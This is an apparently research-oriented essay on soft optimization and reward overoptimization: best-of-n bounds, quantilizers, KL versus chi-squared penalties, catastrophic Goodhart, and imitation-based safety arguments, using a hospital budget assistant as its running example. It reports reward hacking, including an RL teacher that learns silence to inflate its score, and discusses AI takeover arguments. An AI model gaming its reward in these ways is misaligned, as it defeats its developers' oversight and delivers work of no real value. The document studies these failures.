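Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. It can return the plan without hospitals only if at least one of the n outputs is that plan. If the reference policy produces the plan with probability p, best-of-n sampling therefore returns it with probability at most n times p. If p is one in a billion and the hospital's assistant writes sixteen drafts, that probability is at most sixteen in a billion, however much the reward model overrates the plan.

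The same cap follows from an exact formula derived in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), which assumes that no two outputs have equal scores. Let F be the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and G the probability that it scores lower than y, so F − G is the probability of drawing y. Best-of-n returns y with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, which is at most n(F − G) because F and G are between 0 and 1.

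Beirami and colleagues prove that ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n, not its exact value as researchers had commonly assumed. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, because selection can at most return the better output every time. The formula is close to exact when each possible output is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to repeat one, as is usually the case with long texts.

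For sixteen drafts, the formula gives 1.84 nats. A policy that only has to stay within 1.84 nats could write the plan without hospitals with a probability of about 0.10, which is millions of times the cap for best-of-16. A KL limit alone would have to be about 0.15 nats to keep that probability below 1%, but even choosing the better of two drafts can move the policy 0.19 nats from the pretrained model.

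A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016, ranks outputs by score and samples from the top fraction q of the reference policy, keeping the relative probabilities of those outputs. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed form in which each output above the cutoff has probability π₀(y)/q. No event can therefore become more than 1/q times as probable as it was under the reference policy, and the KL divergence from that policy is ln(1/q).

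*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal of quantilizers with a heap of apples, one of which is rotten. An apple picked at random from a large class is very likely safe, even if nobody can say whether any particular apple is. The same reasoning limits average harm. If some harm averages h under the reference policy, it averages at most h/q under the quantilizer.

This bound suggests how to choose q. Suppose the reward model overrates the reference policy's budgets by 0.01 points on average. Among the top hundredth, the average overrating is at most 1 point, so if these budgets score 3 on average, they are worth at least 2 on average. Among the top thousandth, the overrating could average 10 points, which might exceed the whole score. *Another view of quantilizers* generalizes the argument. If we know only that a score is accurate on average over the reference policy, and assume its errors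 fall in the worst possible places, the best choice of actions is a quantilizer for some q. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* therefore proposes measuring how reliable a score is on examples held back from training, and allowing more optimization only as reliability improves.

### Why 10 nats can buy such different amounts of risk

Under the best-of-n formula, choosing the best of about 60,000 drafts uses 10 nats. A quantilizer uses the same amount when it samples from the top 1/22,000 of drafts. The table gives the highest probability each method could assign to an event, based on the event's probability under the reference policy.

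| Probability under the reference policy | Any policy within 10 nats | Best of 60,000 | Quantilizer, top 1/22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| One in a billion | 0.52 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 |
| One in a trillion | 0.39 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000002 |

The difference arises because KL divergence is an average of logarithms. Raising the probability of the plan without hospitals from one in a billion to about one half multiplies it by half a billion, but the logarithm of half a billion is only 20, and the average includes that 20 only in the half of cases where the policy writes the plan. If the plan were a thousand times rarer to begin with, the logarithm would increase by just 6.9. Best-of-n and quantilizers limit how many times more probable any output can become, so if the plan were a thousand times rarer in the pretrained model, its maximum probability under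 these methods would also be a thousand times lower.

The first column shows a worst case, which occurs only if the reward model greatly overrates the event. In a milder case, scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution and the plans without hospitals make up the top billionth. The KL-penalized optimum at 10 nats then raises the average score by about 4.5 standard deviations and produces such plans 6% of the time. Best of 60,000 raises the average by about 4.3 standard deviations, and the quantilizer raises it by about 4.1. Both achieve more than nine-tenths of the KL-penalized optimum's gain and are at least a thousand times less likely to produce these plans.

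*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that agents that optimize less strongly will not be a worthwhile safety measure, because the restriction applies equally to everything they plan and do. This drawback does not show up with the normal distribution, which has many outputs nearly as good as the best. If the reference policy solves a hard scheduling problem once in a million attempts, best of 60,000 will solve it at most 6% of the time. The same cap applies to a brilliant plan and a bizarre one if they are equally rare. Best of 60,000 also takes much more computation, because it writes 60,000 drafts of every budget while a trained policy writes one.

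The cap is also guaranteed only when the developer draws n samples and chooses the best one. Training a new model to imitate the winners of best-of-n avoids the repeated sampling but loses the guarantee, because the new model may not reproduce the winners' probabilities for very rare outputs.

### What the overoptimization experiments found

These bounds describe what a limited search could do, and experiments can measure how that search affects quality. The best-known experiments are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human comparisons are expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against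 a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves, where the constants a and b differ between the two methods:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence. The researchers chose this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller b, so their gold scores fell more slowly. The researchers attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves outputs away from the kind the proxy was trained on.

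Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and also before that score began to fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. A policy can change a great deal in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, well-aimed adjustment can change its behaviour substantially.

The researchers found that adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping training early. But the penalty raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warned that this result might be very sensitive to the training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments.

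Some methods train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues used only samples from the reference policy to calculate the most reward that any policy can gain at each KL divergence. The gain at the optimum is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the trained policy and the reference. For normally distributed rewards, this reduces to the older rule that gains grow with the square root of the KL divergence, but other distributions give other curves. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to the limit, while the reinforcement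 learning algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well short. The extra KL divergence that Gao and colleagues observed in reinforcement learning is therefore probably due to weaknesses in those algorithms, not to the KL-penalized objective.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, M comparisons and a KL budget of K allow a gain of at most

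σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first part of the minimum is the usual limit from the KL budget. The second follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, about 2pM of which are relevant. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. With 300,000 comparisons and p at one in a thousand, the limit from the data is about 6.4 nats, and moving further than that from the pretrained model can't raise the true reward. Ten times as many comparisons would add only about 2.3 nats.

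To test the rule, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached by best-of-n grew with the square root of ln M. This relationship fitted the results (R² of 0.95 to 0.99 across settings) far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root did, though plain ln M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. The experiments used no human judgments and selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training policies, so they don't establish a safe KL budget for an actual system. They do suggest that a developer who adds few comparisons has little reason to allow much more movement.

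### When the score has heavy-tailed errors

The experiments showed a peak followed by a decline. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the result can be worse, depending on how often the score's errors are very large. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

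If the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, another policy can have an average score as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the reference policy is as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs such policies by raising the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score, however large t is. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. For t = 10,000, the policy raises a probability of 10⁻¹² to 0.001, and the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it raises 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.00001, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. Both policies gain about 15 points, because scores above t average 1.5t. If the chance of a score above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, raising it to c/t would add about 10 points at either threshold, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

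If the extreme scores come from heavy-tailed error and the true utility is light-tailed, these policies do no better for people than the reference policy. They behave normally almost all the time but very occasionally write something with an enormous, meaningless score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility without limit.

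The distinction also matters for quantilizers, which keep only outputs that score above a threshold. The paper studies this as a second model of optimization. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true utility, the average true utility returns to its original level as the threshold rises, because very high scores then come almost entirely from error. A quantilizer's cap on rare harms still holds, but the cap is useless when q is very small.

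To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 random token strings, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normal and therefore light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found some that the chat model would almost never write. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

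This is only weak reassurance. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of the length tested, so the search could easily have missed a few with enormous scores. The two models are also small and old. Where scores are light-tailed, the reassuring theorem still applies only if errors are independent of true utility. They probably aren't, since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

Selecting for high scores may not raise true utility in the end, even if the scoring errors average to zero at every level of quality. In one example from the paper, true utility is normally distributed, and the score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for mediocre ones. Mediocre outputs with large positive errors then get the highest scores, and as the score threshold rises, average true utility falls back to its starting value.

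The theorems show only that a KL penalty doesn't exclude a catastrophic policy, not that training will find one. A developer can exclude such a policy by capping the reward, but a cap can distort tasks where extreme results really occur, such as financial trading. Kwa and colleagues conclude that something other than the KL penalty must explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

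### Coverage, and penalties for leaving the data

A reward model's errors depend on whether its training data contain outputs like those the policy will produce. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They called a response unsupported if any of its tokens (words or parts of words) had zero probability, given the preceding text, under the distribution of the reward model's training data. A proxy reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.91% of comparisons between supported responses but on only 58.10% of those between unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

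A KL penalty is a poor remedy for this, since it measures distance from the reference policy and ignores where the comparisons lie. It can discourage a change to a well-covered kind of budget as much as an equally large change to an uncovered one. It is also lenient towards rare outputs. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports an argument by Huang and colleagues that KL penalties can be too weak to prevent reward hacking, meaning that a policy exploits errors in its score. They propose a chi-squared penalty, which replaces the average logarithm of the probability ratio with the average of the ratio itself:

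χ² = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π₀(y) − 1.

Limiting χ² restricts rare outputs far more than limiting KL does. The quantilizer that used 10 nats has a χ² of about 22,000. At that χ² limit, a policy could write the plan without hospitals with probability at most 0.005, compared with 0.52 under the KL limit. Under a χ² penalty of strength λ, an output's optimal probability grows in proportion to its reward above a cutoff, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. A one-in-a-billion output would therefore need a reward advantage of about a billion times λ, instead of 20.7β, to become as likely as all others together.

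The penalty can also apply to best-of-n. With a large n, best-of-n still selects the fairly common outputs that the score overrates most. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) adds a penalty based on coverage and proves that this version can mitigate reward hacking. It also argues that researchers should judge best-of-n by how often a human or a strong model prefers its outputs, because reward models learn from comparisons, usually without a true numerical reward to match.

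Another remedy is to make the reward model itself pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) first train a reward model as usual. They then repeatedly select the best of several outputs according to that model and train it to score the selected outputs lower relative to ordinary ones. The model must still predict the human comparisons, so outputs keep high scores only where the comparisons support them. On a summarization task, this raised best-of-n's win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%.

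The researchers also trained a policy on the pessimistic scores with no KL penalty. It moved far from the data's distribution and still performed well, so distance alone doesn't prove that a policy is exploiting its score. However, the method's theoretical guarantee applies only to comparisons with policies that the data cover.

Dai and colleagues penalize unsupported outputs directly. Their training method estimates the future reward of each possible next token, assigning the lowest possible value to any token that the reward data don't support and leaving the other estimates unchanged. In theory, the policy then improves steadily until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens. They report that this prevented overoptimization better than the other methods they tested, in experiments that again used a gold model in place of people.

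Support for each token is still a loose test of whether a plan is familiar. A budget assistant could describe the health system without hospitals in ordinary administrative prose, where each word plausibly follows the ones before it. An assessor would also need to check that past cases support the plan as a whole.

### What survives where there is no true utility

All the results about quality assume that each output has a true utility, which the score may not match. This utility is the value the gold model assigns in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and V in Kwa and colleagues' theorems. A gold model assigns a value to every output, so it is itself a completion, and an experiment that treats those values as the truth cannot show a gap. When the gold score falls, the policy has reached something like a clear violation, because the gold model ranks the new outputs low rather than leaving them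 unranked.

In a gap, human values may supply no such number. No gold score falls to warn the developer, and the reassuring theorem about light-tailed errors has no true utility to raise. The reward model still produces a score, though, and nothing in human judgment opposes it. For any two outputs y and z, the KL-penalized optimum sets the odds at

π(y)/π(z) = [π₀(y)/π₀(z)] · exp( (r(y) − r(z))/β ).

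If human judgment doesn't rank y and z, only the reference policy's habits and the reward model's accidents determine these odds.

None of the limits helps much with a gap that comes from conflict, because a small difference in score can decide almost every budget while staying within limits that sound strict. Suppose the reference policy writes the neonatal plan and the hip plan equally often, and the reward model scores the hip plan 0.1 points higher because it gives longer lists higher scores. With β at 0.02, the optimal policy chooses the hip plan 148 times as often as the neonatal plan. That shift uses less than 0.7 nats, since both plans were already common. Best-of-16 submits the neonatal plan only if all sixteen drafts are neonatal plans, which happens about once in 65,000 budgets. A quantilizer that samples from the top half never submits it.

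Gaps from unfamiliarity are different because the bounds on rare events don't depend on utility, so they still apply unchanged. Best-of-16 makes the plan without hospitals at most sixteen times as likely, whether the plan is good, bad or unranked. The weaker limits from KL and chi-squared budgets also carry over. The quantilizer's bound on average harm doesn't, because it requires a harm that is measurable in principle. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* acknowledges a similar problem, which is that people can label only outcomes they can evaluate, and reliability on familiar cases is weak evidence about situations that never occur in the training data.

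The data limit that Aouad and colleagues derive is also relevant here, although they assume that every response has a true reward. In their model, all responses that appear in no comparison look equally good given the data, so no human judgment supports a policy's further movement among them. A developer could take this as a reason to stop increasing KL divergence once the comparisons can no longer guide the policy.

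A pessimistic rule gives every unsupported output the lowest value. This can keep a system out of the gaps in people's rankings, but it doesn't show how people would rank the outcomes there. It is another way to fill the gaps, and it places all unfamiliar outcomes below all familiar ones. This is a sensible rule for a hospital's budget assistant, and the board could adopt it knowingly, with an exception for small trials. However, it would also reject unfamiliar plans that people would come to value.

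The caps are only as accurate as the estimate of p, which must cover all unfamiliar plans together. One particular health system without hospitals may have a probability of one in a billion, even if the reference policy writes some plan that nobody knows how to judge once in a thousand budgets. At that rate, best-of-16 could submit such a plan up to 1.6% of the time, and best-of-60,000 could submit one almost every time. A hospital could roughly estimate a one-in-a-thousand rate by sampling a thousand budgets, but it could not verify a one-in-a-billion rate this way. It would need other reasons to think that a model trained on human text rarely writes such plans.

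## Checking what imitation of human behaviour rules out

Pretraining teaches a reference policy to predict what people write next, which is the main reason to expect it to write the plan without hospitals very rarely. Hospital administrators don't propose abolishing hospitals, so a good predictor should give such a plan a tiny probability. A policy held close to that predictor should keep producing familiar budgets.

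Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a model trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes the model to be indistinguishable from a person, and a model that seized control and then let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of one.

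Critics object that nobody has taken total control because nobody could, so human behaviour is no evidence of what people would do if they were able to. The same doubt applies to budgets. Administrators may never propose abolishing hospitals because they would reject the idea, or only because they have nothing to replace hospitals with. If they only lack a replacement, their budgets don't show what they would propose once one existed.

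Cohen and Hutter's argument also concerns a model that only imitates. Developers usually then train such a model with reinforcement learning, which can find and amplify behaviour that was unlikely but still possible after imitation training.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

A policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitator that closely matches a person, yet an infinite divergence from the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove this in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* with a two-action example. Suppose a finance director never closes a ward without consulting its staff, but a model of her does so once in 200 decisions. The KL divergence of the director from the model is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats. A trained policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the director, because it sometimes does something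 she never does.

Training a predictor reduces only the director's divergence from the model. It penalizes the model for giving a low probability to what people did, and an action that nobody took never appears in the data. Leaving half a percent of probability on that action lowers the probability of everything else by only half a percent, so training does little to remove it. Reinforcement learning can then make the action certain with a divergence from the model of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats.

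### Why more data doesn't solve the problem

Cohen and colleagues calculate how much probability a very careful imitator must assign to inhuman behaviour. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the person being imitated acts. Each program takes in the history and gives probabilities for the next action. Simpler hypotheses start with more weight, because each extra bit of program length halves the starting weight. Whenever the person acts, hypotheses that gave the action a high probability gain weight relative to the others. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

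Any hypothesis about the finance director can be modified to predict that, once some event E happens, the director will do whatever brings the score close to its maximum. E could be the hospital's first budget above a billion dollars. The modified program needs extra code to recognize E, compute the score and search for a high-scoring policy. If this code takes Δ bits, the modified hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Both hypotheses make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E can't change the ratio of their weights.

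Every hypothesis has a variant like this, and together the variants hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E first happens. From then on, the imitator gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, so the policy's divergence from the imitator is at most Δ · ln 2 nats. Written out in full, the bound is

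KL < ln 2 · [ K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d ].

K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, U is the score, and d is a small constant for the code that joins the parts. The remaining term tells the search when to stop. It involves the product of v, the value that the policy has to beat, and ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. Since v can be any number below the maximum, we can choose one that makes the product simple, though this may lower the score. If all the terms came to 30 bits, the high-scoring policy would diverge from the imitator by about 21 nats, about the same as a policy that makes certain an event the imitator gave a one-in-a-billion chance.

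The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data can only use up simple events that have never happened, and these run out extraordinarily slowly. For example, "the trillionth action" is easy to describe and remains unprecedented until it happens. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy could therefore imitate people without adding any KL divergence until such an event occurs, then diverge by the full amount the KL limit allows.

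The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy exists within a modest budget, but not that training would find it. The danger also depends on the assumption that near-maximal scores are bad for people, which the paper supports by citing Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, among others.

Cohen and colleagues don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure. Limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves from some actions to others, would work much worse. Even with a perfect imitation of the trusted person, a 1% limit would let a policy take the highest-scoring action 1% of the time when that person would never take it. A finite limit on KL divergence at least excludes any action that has zero probability under the reference policy.

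### A teacher that falls silent

To test whether a real language model has similar weaknesses, the researchers used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was then close to the state of the art. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a chat with a student played by Mixtral, which was also the reference policy. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1. The teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over an episode, which ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

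The researchers couldn't find a workable strength for an ordinary KL penalty. Either the reward outweighed the penalty once the teacher found a good strategy, or the teacher never got started. So they built a policy with a fixed KL budget for each episode and gradually raised the budget during training, to a final value of 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments at 20 nats and four at 10, and discarded one of the four because its teacher earned much less reward than the others.

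With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student's replies became empty too. An empty reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5, but it uses very few tokens. Suppose an empty exchange takes 8 tokens, while a warm one takes 60 and scores 0.9. In 240 tokens, thirty empty exchanges would earn 15 points, while four warm ones would earn 3.6.

The teacher used much of its budget on the first few replies. After several empty exchanges, Mixtral predicts more of them, so staying silent uses almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges, which again used budget mostly just once. With a budget of 10 nats, it could not switch spacing or ensure that replies were empty, but it still used nearly the whole budget to move towards silence, with moderate success.

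GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the policy named first, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

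Cohen and colleagues argue that Mixtral gave silence more probability than people would. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was more than 10 nats away from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't measure it. Web text may also contain many broken transcripts, which Mixtral could have been imitating correctly.

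The experiment supports the claim that an imitator assigns some probability to simple, inhuman behaviour and that reinforcement learning can amplify that behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't confirm that high-scoring policies are generally simple. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian reasoner, and the set-up didn't include a specific unprecedented event to trigger the change.

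Human values also rank the outcome the teacher reached. A silent teacher is dull and perhaps condescending, and people can easily rank it below one who answers. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be an assistant that submits blank budgets.

Silence takes few nats because it has a short description, unlike a detailed design for a health system without hospitals. The theorem also allows for intricate plans, because "do whatever scores highest" is a short description even if the resulting plan is very long. But an imitator can give that plan extra probability only if it can work out what scores highest. Mixtral almost certainly can't do this for a health system, so the experiment is better evidence about crude behaviour than about inventive plans.

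In a forum discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compared the result to adversarial examples, in which a small change to an image makes a classifier badly wrong. The reader suggested measuring KL divergence on a summary of the text as well as on its tokens, because a strange policy can produce text that looks normal token by token but has a strange summary. The hospital could check how probable a summary such as "closes every hospital" is under its reference policy, though the reader cautioned that the idea needs testing.

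### Ordinary actions that lead to unfamiliar states

Even a perfect model of how people act might not keep outcomes familiar, because small changes in actions can add up. Suppose the hospital's assistant also sets the number of staffed beds each week, always 1% lower than the week before. Each decision looks like one an administrator might make, but after two years only about 35% of the beds are still staffed.

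*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied this problem with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy chose insulin doses, and its score put too much weight on insulin's cost. One policy stayed close to the starting policy's actions, giving slightly less insulin, but the patients' typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

The researchers compared penalties on changes in actions with penalties on changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in three simulations. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence, and each figure is the median of five runs at the penalty's best strength.

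| Simulation | Starting policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |

Penalizing actions prevented the worst results everywhere, but in the glucose and pandemic simulations it didn't improve on the starting policy. In traffic control, it worked nearly as well as the penalty on states and actions. The researchers used the true reward to find each penalty's best strength, which a developer who knows only the score couldn't do. However, the occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths than the action penalty.

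Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the occupancy penalty. Let r be the correlation between the score and the true reward over the states and actions that the starting policy visits, and let g be the policy's gain in score, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

(1/r) · ( g − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. If r is 0.8, g is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, and the true reward may have fallen. The researchers show that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

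This is consistent with the bound on rare events, since "glucose becomes dangerous" is an event and a KL budget for the whole episode limits its probability. But a small limit on each step can still allow a large total. For example, 0.01 nats per step allows 50 nats over 5,000 steps.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, because the policy's only state is the prompt it receives. They differ when an assistant acts repeatedly and its actions affect the states it faces next. A penalty on states then discourages the system from reaching unfamiliar outcomes. The penalty doesn't require people to rank those outcomes, but the guarantee about true reward does.

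The penalty on states is harder to apply, though. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish states reached by the new policy from those reached by the starting policy. This was practical in a simulator, where both policies could run many times. A hospital can't repeat a year under each policy, and a record of only beds and costs would miss changes in anything else, such as patients' trust in their doctors.

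### Text about outcomes that people only imagined

Human text includes novels, utopias, philosophical thought experiments and sales pitches as well as records of what people chose to do. Many of these describe worlds that nobody has had to choose or live in. A model trained on human text can therefore readily describe a society without hospitals, even though people have few considered judgments about living in one. A high probability under the reference policy shows that a text is familiar, but not that people know the kind of outcome it describes.

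Cohen and Hutter discuss a related worry, that an imitator might treat its own actions as part of a story about an AI that takes over the world. They reply that an imitator has little reason to make this mistake unless its prompt begins such a story. Even then, it would write what a human author would write, and human authors can describe a takeover without being able to plan one that works.

This reply also gives some protection against the plan without hospitals. An assistant asked for next year's budget should rarely write science fiction, and if it did, the plan would probably lack the details needed to carry it out. The protection is weaker if someone asks the assistant to be visionary, or if its reward model gives bold plans higher scores. Any estimate of how often the reference policy writes unfamiliar plans should therefore use the prompts the hospital will use.

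### Does the theorem apply to real models?

Cohen and colleagues call their reliance on Solomonoff induction the main limitation of their negative results. No real system considers every program, and the program lengths in the bound depend on the programming language, so we can't use the theorem to set a safe KL budget for a particular model. They argue that Solomonoff induction formalizes extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and that if such reasoning goes wrong, we should be wary of machine learning systems that come closer to it.

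A real model may also generalize human restraint. If it sees many examples of administrators who consult staff, obey the law and avoid irreversible changes, it might learn that people also do so in new circumstances. It could then give an inhuman action much less probability than the theorem requires of the ideal imitator. We can't tell from theory alone whether models do this, and the silent teacher is only one piece of evidence that one model didn't do so reliably.

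Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator has little reason to believe in sudden exceptions. They call it "curiously cumbersome" to suppose that people act like humans in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones. This is compatible with the theorem, whose proof depends on such hypotheses, because a cumbersome hypothesis still gets a small but nonzero weight. If the weight is one in a billion, an imitator acting alone will almost never follow the hypothesis, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a budget of 21 nats could follow it every time. Imitation could therefore be safe on its own but a poor constraint on a strong optimizer.

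An assessor can estimate these small probabilities without drawing a billion samples. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so the assessor can write an unfamiliar plan, put it after an unusual but realistic prompt, and calculate how likely the model is to produce it. This gives only a lower limit on the total probability of unfamiliar plans, because the assessor can't write them all. But a surprisingly high figure would still show that imitation doesn't rule them out.

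### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps only the leading hypotheses about the person. A hypothesis qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all others at least as likely. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

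Suppose two hypotheses about the finance director remain. One gives the neonatal plan a probability of 0.5, the hip plan 0.5 and the plan without hospitals 0. The other gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The pessimistic imitator chooses the neonatal plan with probability 0.4 and the hip plan with probability 0.5, and never chooses the plan without hospitals. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it asks the director. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two hypotheses, so it would give the plan without hospitals some probability, which reinforcement learning could amplify.

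The guarantee requires the correct description of the person to be among the hypotheses. If its starting weight is w, it stays among the leading hypotheses forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance that it ever drops out is at most one in a thousand. As long as it remains, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person, and it never takes an action that the person would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

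The imitator asks for help less often as it learns, which it must do to be useful. If the probability of asking is cubed and summed over all time steps, the expected total is finite. In a simulated travel agency, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million hypotheses and α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which needed a recommendation, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run across 20 runs, and no client left. The theoretical bound is far too loose to predict this result, because it contains a factor of 1/α³, which here is 10⁴².

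The exact method would have to track an enormous set of hypotheses and their weights, and nobody yet knows how to approximate it well for language models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this caution, because the reward models they trained shared errors that disagreement between the models didn't reveal. A developer would also have to choose α without knowing w, and a real person may not match any hypothesis exactly.

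The remedy also limits what the system can achieve. One participant in the forum discussion argued that people can judge a wider range of goals than of methods. They might gladly reward an AI for curing malaria even if it took some steps that no person would think of. A pessimistic imitator would stop and ask at those steps, and the participant wondered what its questions would look like. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) applies a similar idea to an agent that pursues reward, and gives informal reasons to expect the agent to do modestly better than a human mentor.

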